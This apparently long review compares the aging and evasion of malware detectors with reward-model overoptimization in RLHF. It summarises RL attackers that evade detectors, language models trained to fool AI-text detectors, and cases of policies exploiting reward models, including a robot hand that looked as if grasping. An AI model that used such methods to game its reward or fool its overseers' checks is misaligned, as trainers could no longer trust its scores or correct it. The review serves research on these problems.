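| Android, 2013–2018 | Neural network | 57.0 | 76.8 | 89.0 |
| Windows, 2020 | XGBoost | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Windows, 2018 | XGBoost | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
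| PDF, 2012 | Random forest | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.8 |

On the Android data, where drift did the most damage, ADAPT recovered between half and two-thirds of what true labels recovered. It still used some labels, because Alam and colleagues tuned it on six further months of labelled Android apps, trying 200 combinations of settings. Its errors also accumulated. In the longer Android test, the detectors mislabelled more and more harmless apps as malware, especially after about four years. Some older self-training methods failed much sooner, and one reduced F1 on the PDF files to 29.7.

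A few human labels helped more than all of these guesses. In a separate experiment on the 2020–2021 apps, Alam and colleagues added 50 human labels a month to XGBoost's training set. Its F1 was 62.5 when they picked the 50 apps at random, 81.3 when they picked the apps with the least certain predictions, and 81.7 when they also used ADAPT. On the older Android apps, the scores were 79.2, 88.7 and 89.4. The 2020–2021 scores with chosen labels are well above the 68.3 in the table above for retraining on every true label. The two experiments therefore probably differ in their tuning or data, and only comparisons within each are safe.

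Minnei and colleagues likewise found that pseudo-labels helped mainly when people labelled less than 2% of new files. They retrained the detector on the human labels before using it to generate pseudo-labels, which reduces early mistakes. In their abstract, they attribute the 90% reduction in annotation to combining active learning with pseudo-labels, but active learning alone achieved nearly all of it.

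### Refusing to decide

A detector can also set aside files it is likely to misclassify. Kan and colleagues tested a method that quarantines apps that fit their predicted class unusually badly compared with known examples. Over 48 months, DREBIN quarantined 29,391 apps, about 15% of the total, and its AUT rose from 0.496 to 0.537. That is a small gain for the work if people then have to inspect the quarantined apps, which would take a year at 80 a day. Labelling 1,993 apps for retraining had raised the AUT to 0.632.

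DeepDrebin benefited more. It quarantined 35,127 apps and reached an F1 of 0.613 over four years. In the first two years it scored 0.779, slightly above the 0.775 it achieved when Kan and colleagues labelled a quarter of all apps for retraining. Rejection can therefore delay decay, but it does not update the detector, and its advantage over retraining had disappeared by the end of the four years. These scores also somewhat overstate performance, because F1 covers only the apps that the detector classified.

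If people label the quarantined apps and the detector retrains on them, rejection becomes a form of active learning. DRMD, which had the best three-year average of the seven detectors compared above, combines rejection with active learning. McFadden and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train it to choose among three actions: call the app harmless, call it malware or refuse to decide. It gains points for correct verdicts and loses them for wrong ones, and these gains and losses are about ten times larger for malware. Refusing loses points if the verdict would have been right and can gain some if it would have been wrong.

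They first tested a version without the option to refuse, under fixed monthly budgets. On Hypercube apps from after the training year, using DREBIN's features, its AUT was 0.61 with no new labels, 0.72 with 50 labels a month and 0.77 with 400. The first 50 labels raised AUT about twice as much as the next 350. Setting aside the 400 least certain apps each month, without retraining, gave an AUT of 0.75, and adding 50 labels a month raised that to 0.82.

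DRMD scored higher than the best conventional detector without updates but gained less from labels. On the older Transcendent archive with the same features, DRMD scored 0.58 and the conventional detector 0.53 when neither received updates. With 400 labels a month, DRMD scored 0.73 and the conventional detector 0.82. An operator who plans to retrain could therefore choose the wrong detector by relying on an evaluation without retraining.

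Letting the detector's refusals determine the number of labels caused a different problem: a detector that is confidently wrong refuses few apps, so it gets little of the evidence that would correct it. When McFadden and colleagues set no extra penalty for refusals, DRMD refused 53 Hypercube apps a month, retrained on them and reached 0.72. Under the highest penalty, it refused about five a month and reached 0.61. On Transcendent, it refused fewer than three a month and scored 0.54, four points below the best conventional detector. Guaranteeing a minimum number of labels each month largely solved the problem.

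### Late labels and wrong labels

Most of these experiments assume that correct labels are available when it is time to retrain. In practice, files wait in a queue for an analyst or for a sandbox, an isolated system that runs them and records what they do. VirusTotal's verdicts also settle slowly, so the labels Kan and colleagues used to retrain DREBIN may not have been available until long after the month in question. Even the AUT of 0.794 is therefore probably optimistic.

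Botacin and Gomes, in *Towards more realistic evaluations*, measured the effect of delayed detection. They divided a timestamped collection of Android apps into 250 batches of 500 and retrained a random forest whenever its errors triggered an alarm. Instead of F1, they used exposure, which counts a malicious app once for every batch during which it remains undetected. An app missed for ten batches adds ten to the total, so a detector that catches up quickly has lower exposure.

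In Botacin and Gomes's experiments, retraining after alarms cut exposure by about half when labels were available immediately. Exposure rose by 50% when labels arrived 61 batches late with one type of alarm and 81 batches late with another. These delays are between a quarter and a third of the whole stream. With longer delays, retraining was no better than leaving the detector alone. They measured delay in batches rather than days, so we can't tell from their results how many weeks a company could wait for labels.

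They also used a second classifier to supply pseudo-labels until the correct ones arrived. This offset most of the harm from a delay of 21 batches, but less of the harm from a delay of 71. Pseudo-labels may be more useful as a temporary substitute for human labels than as a permanent one, because the correct label eventually overrides each mistake. Reward model developers can avoid this gap in labels by pausing training while people label the policy's latest answers.

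Wrong labels can also change which updates are worth making. When Chen and colleagues retrained detectors on correct labels, refreshing the feature set made almost no difference, but it mattered when they tested detectors that update themselves using less accurate labels. An operator who relied only on the first result would think the original features were good enough, and might lose accuracy in deployment, where some labels are wrong.

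## Detectors attacked by an opponent that learns

Archived malware can't adapt to the detector it is used to test, whereas a policy adapts to its reward model. The closest parallel to a policy in security is an attacker that learns from a detector's verdicts. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden and colleagues built such an attacker for Android malware and measured how well new, old, retrained and hardened detectors withstand it.

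### An attacker that gets only a verdict

REPLICANT is a policy trained by reinforcement learning. At each step, it either submits a malicious app to the detector or makes one more change to the app, chosen from a fixed list of changes that keep the malware working. The detector returns only a label, "malware" or "harmless", with no score. In training, the policy gains 100 points when an app is labeled harmless and loses one point for each change and each rejected submission, so it learns to evade the detector in few steps.

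The attacker trains its policy on a practice detector built from separate data, rather than on the real one, and then gets at most twenty submissions per app against the real detector. McFadden and colleagues used seven designs, three feature sets and two training years for both the practice and the real detectors, which gives 1,764 pairings. They tested only malware that every detector caught in its original form.

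| Attack | Success when the practice detector resembles the target | Success over all pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, up to 20 submissions | 96.6% | 78.8% |
| Random changes, up to 20 submissions | 62.6% | 59.4% |
| Apps that had already fooled the practice detector | 59.4% | 43.3% |

The learned policy needed 3.6 submissions per app on average in the favourable case and 7.4 across all pairings. When the practice detector differed from the target in design, features and training year, the policy still succeeded 73.0% of the time.

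Over all pairings, random changes did three-quarters as well as the learned policy, so much of the danger comes from the list of available changes and the ability to retry. Learning added about 19 points. The policy also transferred to new detectors much better than the particular apps it had produced. When detectors differed only in training year, the policy's success rate stayed at 96.6%, which suggests that a defender can't stop such an attacker just by training the same design on another year's apps.

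A detector's design gave limited protection. RAMDA and SecSVM, the two built to resist evasion, missed 99.9% and 98.2% of the altered malware when conditions favoured the attacker. DRMD, the detector trained by reinforcement learning, did best, but the attacker still evaded it 90.2% of the time. That rate fell to 41.1% when the attacker had practised on a detector that had nothing in common with DRMD.

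Detectors that perform well on ordinary malware can still be vulnerable to attack. Raising the labelling threshold from two antivirus products to four made the detectors miss less malware, but it also raised the attacker's success rate across all pairings to 94.1%. McFadden and colleagues attribute part of this rise to the practice detectors, which also improved and so better prepared the attacker for the targets.

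### Whether age makes a detector easier to evade

The attacks above used malware from the year after the detector's training data. McFadden and colleagues repeated them with malware from other years:

| Date of the malware | Learned policy | Random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training year | 70.0% | 46.2% |
| One year later | 78.7% | 58.9% |
| Two years later | 89.4% | 77.1% |
| Three years later | 95.4% | 87.6% |

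The last row covers only detectors trained on 2021 data, because the archive ends in 2024. By that year, those detectors missed 95.0% of malware even without an attack. The few malicious apps that every detector still caught may have been close to the boundary, where a small change is enough to evade detection. The policy's lead over random changes shrank from 24 points to 8, so evading an old detector takes little skill.

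*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* examines the same question over a longer period, using KronoDroid, a collection of Android apps from 2008 to 2020. It tests seven kinds of model, each trained on one year and attacked with altered inputs from later years. Accuracy on altered inputs fell further below its training-year level as the gap between training and test grew, with a correlation between 0.56 and 0.76, depending on the features and on whether the apps ran on real phones or in an emulator.

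This is weaker evidence than it appears, because accuracy on altered inputs also falls when a detector gets worse in general. With features recorded while the apps ran, the attack reversed only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct classifications, so nearly all of the lost accuracy was ordinary decay, yet the correlations were still 0.56 and 0.68. With features read from the app's files, the attack reversed about a fifth of correct classifications, but its median success rate was almost the same on later years as in the training year. The rate did rise for some models trained on the earliest years.

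The attacks were also too weak to settle whether age raises vulnerability. The attacker never submitted anything to the target. It altered inputs to fool a simple practice model (a logistic regression) and relied on the same inputs fooling the target. It changed the numbers that describe an app rather than a working app, and one of the two attack methods lost almost all its effect once the experimenters restricted it to valid numbers. The REPLICANT results are better evidence that age raises vulnerability, although they come from a single archive.

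### Adversarial training

Defenders can respond by retraining a detector on inputs built to fool it, which is adversarial training. In its general form, it is a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

minimize over φ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over x′ in Δ(x) of L(f_φ(x′), y) ].

Here x is an app, y is its correct label, and f_φ is a detector with adjustable weights φ. The loss L grows as the detector's output moves away from y, and Δ(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the attacker could produce. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the altered version with the highest loss, and the defender solves the outer minimum by choosing the weights that make the average of these highest losses as low as possible.

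Defenders usually have far too many altered versions to check, so they estimate the inner maximum by running an attack. The estimate depends on how good that attack is and on whether Δ includes everything a real attacker can do. McFadden and colleagues tested both conditions.

They hardened each detector in fifteen rounds. In each round, they trained a new attacker against the current detector, collected every altered app that got through, added these to the training data and retrained the detector. This white-box attacker was stronger than the one described above, with access to the target's confidence scores and no limit on submissions.

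After fifteen rounds of hardening, a newly trained white-box attacker succeeded 9.9% of the time on average. APG, an older attack that the hardening hadn't used, succeeded 16.3% of the time. Hardening the detectors against APG instead protected them much less. APG then succeeded 35.6% of the time and REPLICANT 62.4%. McFadden and colleagues explain that APG keeps making the same few changes, so the detector trains on little else.

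A hardened detector can also look more secure than it is because the attacker's training budget is small. In a smaller experiment that kept this budget constant, the number of new evasive apps fell from 15,776 in the first round to 88 in the eleventh, and a defender could easily have concluded that few weaknesses remained. When McFadden and colleagues doubled the budget every five rounds, the eleventh round produced 3,444 evasive apps.

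Hardening made the detectors somewhat worse at first but slightly more durable. Average F1 in the first month fell from 80.4% to 74.8%, while the average over three years rose from 26.7% to 29.5%. The trade-off was largest for SecSVM, whose F1 was 18 points lower in the first month but more than 7 points higher over three years.

The most serious weakness appeared when the attacker could make changes the detectors had not been hardened against. McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors against half of the list of changes, and an attacker limited to that half succeeded 8.7% of the time. They then gave the attacker the rest of the list in steps, and with the full list it succeeded 91.3% of the time. The hardening had mostly taught the detectors to resist particular changes, not attacks in general. Nobody can list all the ways a language model might phrase an answer, whereas malware defenders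 can at least try to list the changes that leave a malicious app working.

### Retraining and hardening solve different problems

A deployed detector faces both ordinary drift and deliberate attack, so McFadden and colleagues compared five ways of maintaining a detector over the three years after its training data ended. Active learning added labels each month for the 400 apps the detector was least certain about, which is five days' work at 80 files a day. The interleaved method added a monthly round of adversarial training on that month's malware. The table gives AUT as a percentage for F1 and attack success. The black-box attacker sees only the detector's verdicts.

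| Maintenance | F1 | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9 | 93.9 |
| Active learning | 49.8 | 98.2 | 88.5 |
| Adversarial training at the start | 29.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Adversarial training at the start, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Active learning interleaved with adversarial training | 49.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Active learning nearly doubled F1 but left the detectors almost as easy to attack as before. Hardening stopped nearly all the attacks but did little to counter drift. When active learning followed the initial hardening, F1 recovered, but attack success rose from 0.1% to 19.4%, so retraining on ordinary apps had undone part of the protection. Only the interleaved method did well on both F1 and resistance to attack.

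However, McFadden and colleagues trained the attackers in this test only once, in the detector's training period, and never let them adapt to the updated detectors. The bad result for active learning still stands, because an outdated attacker succeeded 98.2% of the time after three years of monthly retraining, and one that kept learning would presumably do at least as well. The good result for interleaving is uncertain. Hardened detectors held the fixed white-box attacker to a 0.1% success rate, but a newly trained attacker reached 9.9% in the earlier experiment, which covered two years of malware rather than three. The 0.6% for the interleaved method is probably too low as well, and nobody has yet measured by how much.

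The KronoDroid study also suggests that retraining doesn't remove the weaknesses an attacker uses. For features read from the app's files, retraining on all earlier years raised accuracy on altered inputs from 49.8% to 56.3% for apps run in an emulator and from 59.6% to 61.5% for apps run on phones. The retrained models did better mainly because they made fewer mistakes before the attack. The share of correct verdicts that the attack overturned actually rose, from 22.2% to 25.6% for apps run in an emulator and from 18.2% to 23.6% for apps run on phones.

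Refreshing a reward model with new human comparisons could improve its average accuracy without fixing the errors that a policy exploits, just as 400 labels a month did for the detectors. But if the compared answers come from the policy in training, they include ones that exploit the reward model. Labelling those answers has some of the benefits of both active learning and adversarial training, provided that people notice what is wrong with them.

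### A language model rewarded for fooling a detector

Detectors of AI-written text offer a closer parallel, because the attacker can be a language model trained in almost the same way as a policy in RLHF. PAN and ELOQUENT, two groups that run research competitions, hold a joint contest in which PAN's entrants build detectors and ELOQUENT's entrants try to produce text that gets past them (PAN, *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026*). In the 2025 contest, the best of 24 detectors had an overall score of 0.99, but the most difficult set of ELOQUENT texts passed as human about 63% of the time, averaged over all the detectors (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*).

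*Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (Tommasel and Rodriguez, 2026) describes training a small language model, the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, to evade detection in the 2026 contest. The team had no access to the official detectors, so they built a practice detector modelled on one of the best from 2025, which reached an F1 of 99% on that year's validation data. The reward for each text was one minus the practice detector's estimated probability that a machine had written it. The rest of the procedure was the usual one, including the KL penalty.

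They tried several values of the penalty constant τ and tested the results on 66 writing prompts:

| Model | Texts that passed as human | Average length in words | Repetition of three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.5% | 551 | 0.04 |
| Trained, τ = 0.05 | 98.5% | 374 | 0.11 |
| Trained, τ = 0.10 | 80.3% | 434 | 0.21 |

With no penalty, the model ended up repeating the same tokens. With τ at 0.5 or 1, the penalty outweighed the reward and the model learned nothing useful. The range of penalty settings between these two failures was fairly narrow, and the setting with the highest reward still produced worse text than the untrained model.

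The 98.5% pass rate also depended on selecting among several outputs after training. For each prompt, the model could write up to ten texts, stopping when the practice detector gave one a low enough probability of being machine-written. If none qualified, the text with the lowest probability became the entry. With only one attempt, 59.1% of texts passed. The untrained model also had ten attempts and succeeded on only one prompt, so training accounts for most of the gain.

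The model evaded detection mainly by writing more simply. Its texts were shorter and easier to read, with a less varied vocabulary, even though short texts usually have a higher share of distinct words. Repetition alone doesn't explain the evasion, because the model trained with the larger penalty repeated itself more and evaded less. Tommasel and Rodriguez conclude that the model had found ways of writing that exploited the practice detector. They didn't have people rate the texts, so the experiment has no equivalent of a gold reward, the more trusted score that would show whether the writing had become more human.

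### Detectors outside the training loop

The near-perfect result against the practice detector transferred only partly to the official detectors. The model trained with τ at 0.05 came sixth in the contest with a score of 0.320, where lower is better. The leaderboard in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) lists 0.144 for the winner and 0.926 for the tenth entry. Tommasel and Rodriguez also entered a version in which they had trained only a small set of added weights. It had passed the practice detector 80.3% of the time, 18 points less often than their main entry, but came seventh with almost the same official score, 0.338. Most of the main entry's extra success seems to have been specific to the practice detector. Tommasel and Rodriguez don't report an official score for the untrained model, so we can't tell how much the training helped overall.

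A similar attack transferred much better. In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) trained a language model to rewrite AI-generated texts. The reward combined the scores of two detectors with a small bonus for staying close to the original meaning. They tested the model on 14,656 texts, with one attempt per text, against those two detectors and two others. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human-written texts. The table shows the share of AI-generated texts that each detector caught.

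| Detector | Used in the reward | Original text | Ordinary paraphrase | Rewritten by the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Yes | 20.3% | 11.1% | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Yes | 38.8% | 14.8% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | No | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.2% |
| MAGE | No | 84.3% | 72.0% | 8.9% |

Ordinary paraphrasing, with no feedback from any detector, cut Binoculars' detection rate by more than half, so the training caused only part of that detector's collapse. The MAGE result is stronger evidence of the training's effect, because paraphrasing alone had barely affected that detector.

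At least two differences could explain why this attack transferred better than the contest entry. Ranganath and Ramesh used two detectors of different types in the reward, which discourages tricks that work on only one. Three of their four detectors were also weak at this threshold before the attack, whereas the contest's detectors came from teams that expected evasion. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, and neither compares one detector with two in otherwise identical training.

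Optimization pushed the rewritten texts' scores past those of real human writing. In random pairs of one rewritten text and one human text, Binoculars rated the rewritten text as more human about 94% of the time. A defender who knew this could in principle treat an unusually human score as suspicious. A reward model's developers might likewise be wary of scores well above those of the best human answers.

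The attack also damaged the texts, which a separate language model rated 2.5 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.8 for ordinary paraphrases. The similarity measure in the reward was still 0.90 out of 1, but a stricter test of whether the original and rewritten texts imply each other gave 0.32, compared with 0.97 for ordinary paraphrases. The bonus for preserving meaning was therefore a poor safeguard, partly because Ranganath and Ramesh weighted it a tenth as heavily as evasion and partly because the similarity measure could stay high while the meaning changed.

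Hardening affects text detectors much as it affects malware detectors. Galat and Rizoiu retrained a detector on texts produced with the method that won the 2025 contest. Those texts had fooled an ordinary detector 57% to 99% of the time, depending on which language model wrote them, but fooled the retrained one at most 2.5% of the time. Two new kinds of text then fooled a further hardened version 65% and 85% of the time.

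Hardening removed some weak points but also created others. Of eleven styles that Galat and Rizoiu tested, those that worked best on the hardened detector mostly failed against three ordinary ones, and vice versa. One style fooled the ordinary detectors 93% of the time and never fooled the hardened one. Running both types together would catch that style, but one of the two new kinds of text fooled the hardened detector 65% of the time and each ordinary detector at least 97% of the time.

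They also tried to counter the other new kind by adding about 1,000 human-written passages in a similar style to the training data. The evasion rate rose slightly, from 80% to 85%. The added passages apparently taught the detector to accept the style, but not to tell human from machine writing within it. Training on the new evasive texts themselves might work better, as it did with the 2025 method, but Galat and Rizoiu did not test that.

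## Reward models under optimization with a simulated judge

Research on reward models depends on a more trusted judge of the writing, which Tommasel and Rodriguez's experiment lacked. To find the point where a policy stops improving and starts exploiting its scorer, researchers need trusted judgements of its answers at many stages of optimization, and again for each model size and amount of data. Hiring people to make these judgements would be very expensive, because answers from neighbouring stages differ so little in quality that telling them apart takes many comparisons.

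Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model as the judge and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model and had the gold model score the resulting answers. The gold reward is the average of those scores, shifted so that it is zero for the starting policy and scaled so that one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores.

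The experimenters optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a fixed policy generates n answers to each prompt, and the experimenters keep the one that the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the policy's weights change at every step, as in ordinary RLHF. With both methods, the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. The stage after the peak is called overoptimization.

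### Two formulas and the lifetimes they imply

Gao and colleagues measured optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For best-of-n sampling this has a simple formula,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers costs about 5.9 nats and choosing the best of 60,000 costs about 10, so 60 times as much sampling adds only about 4 nats.

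With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold reward R:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly it erodes. Both depend on the reward model and the optimization method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They didn't test the reinforcement learning formula this way, and it can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

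Each formula implies a fixed ratio between the KL divergence at which the gain peaks and the KL divergence at which it returns to zero. These ratios are derived from the fitted curves, not measured.

For best-of-n sampling, the slope of the gold reward curve is α − 2βd, so the reward peaks at d = α/(2β). It returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice as far. Since KL is the square of d, this happens at 4 times the KL of the peak.

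For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold reward is α − β log d − β, so the gold reward peaks where log d = α/β − 1. It returns to zero where log d = α/β. At that point, d is e times its value at the peak, and KL is e² times its value at the peak, or about 7.4 times.

The coefficients cancel out of both ratios. A better reward model has a later peak, but once the policy has passed it, the decline follows the same proportions. Here is an example with invented coefficients:

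| | Best-of-n (α = 1, β = 0.2) | Reinforcement learning (α = 1, β = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest gold reward | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| KL at the peak | 6.25 nats | 20 nats |
| KL when half the gain is gone | 18 nats | 93 nats |
| KL when all the gain is gone | 25 nats | 148 nats |

In this example, the gold reward under best-of-n sampling peaks at about n = 1,400. Raising n to 60,000 lowers it by only 7%, to 1.16. Losing the entire gain would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, far more than anyone will sample.

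Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from its starting point. Gao and colleagues observed that, without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew in proportion to the steps. The entire gain would then disappear after about 2.7 times as many steps as it took to reach the peak. If a run's gold-model score peaked at step 1,000, it would return to its starting value at around step 2,700.

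The formula also shows how precisely a developer has to time the end of a run. If x is the number of steps divided by the number at the peak, the policy's gain is x(1 − log x) times the peak gain. Stopping anywhere between 0.59 and 1.48 times the peak's step count gives at least 90% of the peak gain, but by 2.2 times the peak's step count, half of that gain is gone.

This decline is much smoother than DREBIN's, which came in sudden drops as particular malware families spread. It is smoother partly because the gold reward is an average over many prompts. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score on a single prompt jumped up and down as n increased.

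### What moved the peak

Larger reward models lasted longer. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted reward models of every size, while β fell steadily as the models grew. The position of the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so small changes in β move it a long way. In the example above, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 would raise the KL at the peak from 20 to 41 nats.

More comparisons also helped, although Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold reward, whereas using 8,000 different ones raised it substantially. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since proposed a law relating the amount of data to how far a policy can usefully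 move from its starting point, measured in KL divergence.

The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for a 1.2-billion-parameter one, although the larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward was also nearly the same for both. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner, and they caution that they tried only two sizes.

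The KL penalty did not improve the trade-off either, because the gold reward at any given KL was the same with or without it. The penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL, which had much the same effect as stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues suspect that this result depends on their training settings.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) eliminated overoptimization with a strong penalty, but this considerably reduced performance. Their finding is compatible with the earlier result, since a strong enough penalty would keep the policy from reaching the peak.

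KL is a poor way to compare optimizers. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the answers and to overoptimize them, so a limit of 10 nats that suits best-of-n sampling could stop reinforcement learning long before its gold reward peaks. A well-aimed change can also alter a policy's behaviour greatly while using little KL. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the reward model's own score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

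### Why the gold reward falls

Random error in a reward model doesn't by itself explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose each score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are both normally distributed. Selecting for high scores then partly selects for positive noise, so the gold reward still rises, but more slowly than the score.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped improving the answers. They didn't test this explanation directly, but if it is right, overoptimization has much in common with the aging of malware detectors.

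The explanation fits reinforcement learning better than best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, every answer comes from the starting policy, which also wrote the answers in the training comparisons. Selection can favor rare answers but can't produce new kinds. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that large errors can be enough to cause a fall in true reward under best-of-n sampling, even when the errors are independent of quality. If the true reward has an upper limit and very large errors are common enough, an extreme score is more likely to come from an extreme error than from an excellent answer. Selecting the highest score is then closer to an attacker searching for a detector's mistakes than to ordinary drift.

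A fall isn't inevitable, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a review, gives the example of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks answers perfectly, so optimizing against it does no harm. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four possible curves for methods such as best-of-n sampling: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and immediate decline. They argue that the curve can turn at most once. The analysis by Gui and colleagues allows more turns if the relation between an answer's rank and its quality changes direction several times.

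### The same curve without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. The best-known of these direct alignment methods, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting policy. The policy serves as its own reward model, because an answer's score is the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed its probability.

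Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with seven strengths of KL penalty, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset. All three methods showed the familiar pattern in which win rates rise and then fall with further optimization. Under weak penalties, most 6.9-billion-parameter policies did best after a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest policy began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

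Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. It is therefore uncertain whether the gain from these methods runs out at 7.4 times the peak's KL, as the reinforcement learning formula implies, or at 4 times, as the quadratic in d implies.

Later experiments found the same pattern, with some exceptions. *RePO* (2025) reports a hump for a direct method that doesn't use the starting policy as a reference. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), which used a gold reward model to judge answers, reports that a reweighted version of DPO kept improving or stayed level in later passes through the data, when other methods had stopped improving.

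In *Ultra-DPO* (2026), DPO got steadily better at ranking pairs of answers it hadn't trained on as KL grew, but its win rate against the starting policy peaked and then fell. A developer who tracked only ranking accuracy would have missed the decline. Rafailov and colleagues had likewise found little or no relation between ranking accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC.

*Ultra-DPO* also reports a policy, trained by reinforcement learning against a separate reward model, that improved in both score and win rate over the whole range tested. Its performance may peak beyond that range, since reinforcement learning usually needs more KL to overoptimize, or the reward model's errors may have been too mild to cause a decline.

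### Replications and larger models

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's experiment with publicly available models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. They reproduced the main results qualitatively and also found overoptimization when they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in best-of-n sampling.

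Aouad and colleagues used a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and reward models of up to 4 billion. They trained the reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested best-of-n sampling up to n = 8,192, or about 8 nats. The highest gold reward grew with the number of comparisons, but more and more slowly, even when they added random noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels. As a substitute for reinforcement learning, they gave more weight to high-scoring answers that the starting policy had already written. Because they never trained a policy, they couldn't test what happens when one learns to write new kinds of answers.

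Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, did train policies, and one of their results conflicts with Gao's. Their reward models were language models that compared two short stories and picked the better one, and a 32-billion-parameter model served as the gold judge. At each training step, the policy wrote new pairs of stories, a reward model chose between them, and DPO updated the policy.

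Some of the reward models reasoned in writing before they answered. With a 4-billion-parameter reward model of this kind, the time to the peak depended strongly on the policy's size:

| Policy size (parameters) | Step at which the gold rating peaked |
|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Near the end of the run, about step 460 |
| 4 billion | About 320 |
| 8 billion | About 130 |

Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a reward model's weaknesses sooner. Gao and colleagues had expected this but didn't find it. The difference in units doesn't explain the disagreement, because Gao's larger policy covered less KL per step than the smaller one and peaked at about the same KL, so it should have taken more steps to peak. Differences in the algorithms, tasks or reward models could be responsible. When the reward models answered without reasoning first, larger policies got higher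 gold ratings and the best results came near the end of training.

The reasoning reward models were more accurate on pairs of human-written stories at every size tested, but they trained worse policies, by the gold judge's ratings, in seven of eight matched comparisons. In a separate test, a reasoning model with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same model with 82.3%. This weakens the hypothesis, slightly supported by Gao and colleagues' results, that reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons would resist optimization equally well.

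*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) offers one reason why a more accurate reward model isn't always more useful. If an accurate reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers a policy tends to write, the policy learns slowly and may end up worse within a fixed training budget. In some cases, this happened even when the policy was trained on the true reward.

### What a simulated judge hides

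In these experiments, the gold model is right by definition, but a human judge can be wrong, and a policy can learn to exploit those errors. Gao and colleagues mention a case in which people trained a robotic hand to grasp a ball, and it learned to look as if it was grasping it. The trainers approved because they couldn't see the difference.

Suppose people tend to overrate confident answers. A reward model trained on their choices would reward confidence, and the policy would become more confident even without good reason. A gold model trained on human choices probably has the same bias, so the gold reward would rise while the answers became less reliable. Gao and colleagues consider the omission of such errors the main limitation of their experiment. If people make many of these errors, true quality peaks before the gold reward does, and the lifetimes derived above are too long. Replays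 of malware detectors have a similar limitation, because they count malware as harmless if every antivirus product misses it.

Adding noise to the labels doesn't fill this gap. Coste and colleagues mislabelled a random quarter of their comparisons because human annotators typically agree with one another only 60% to 75% of the time. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as comparisons accumulate, but a bias that most people share becomes easier for a reward model to learn.

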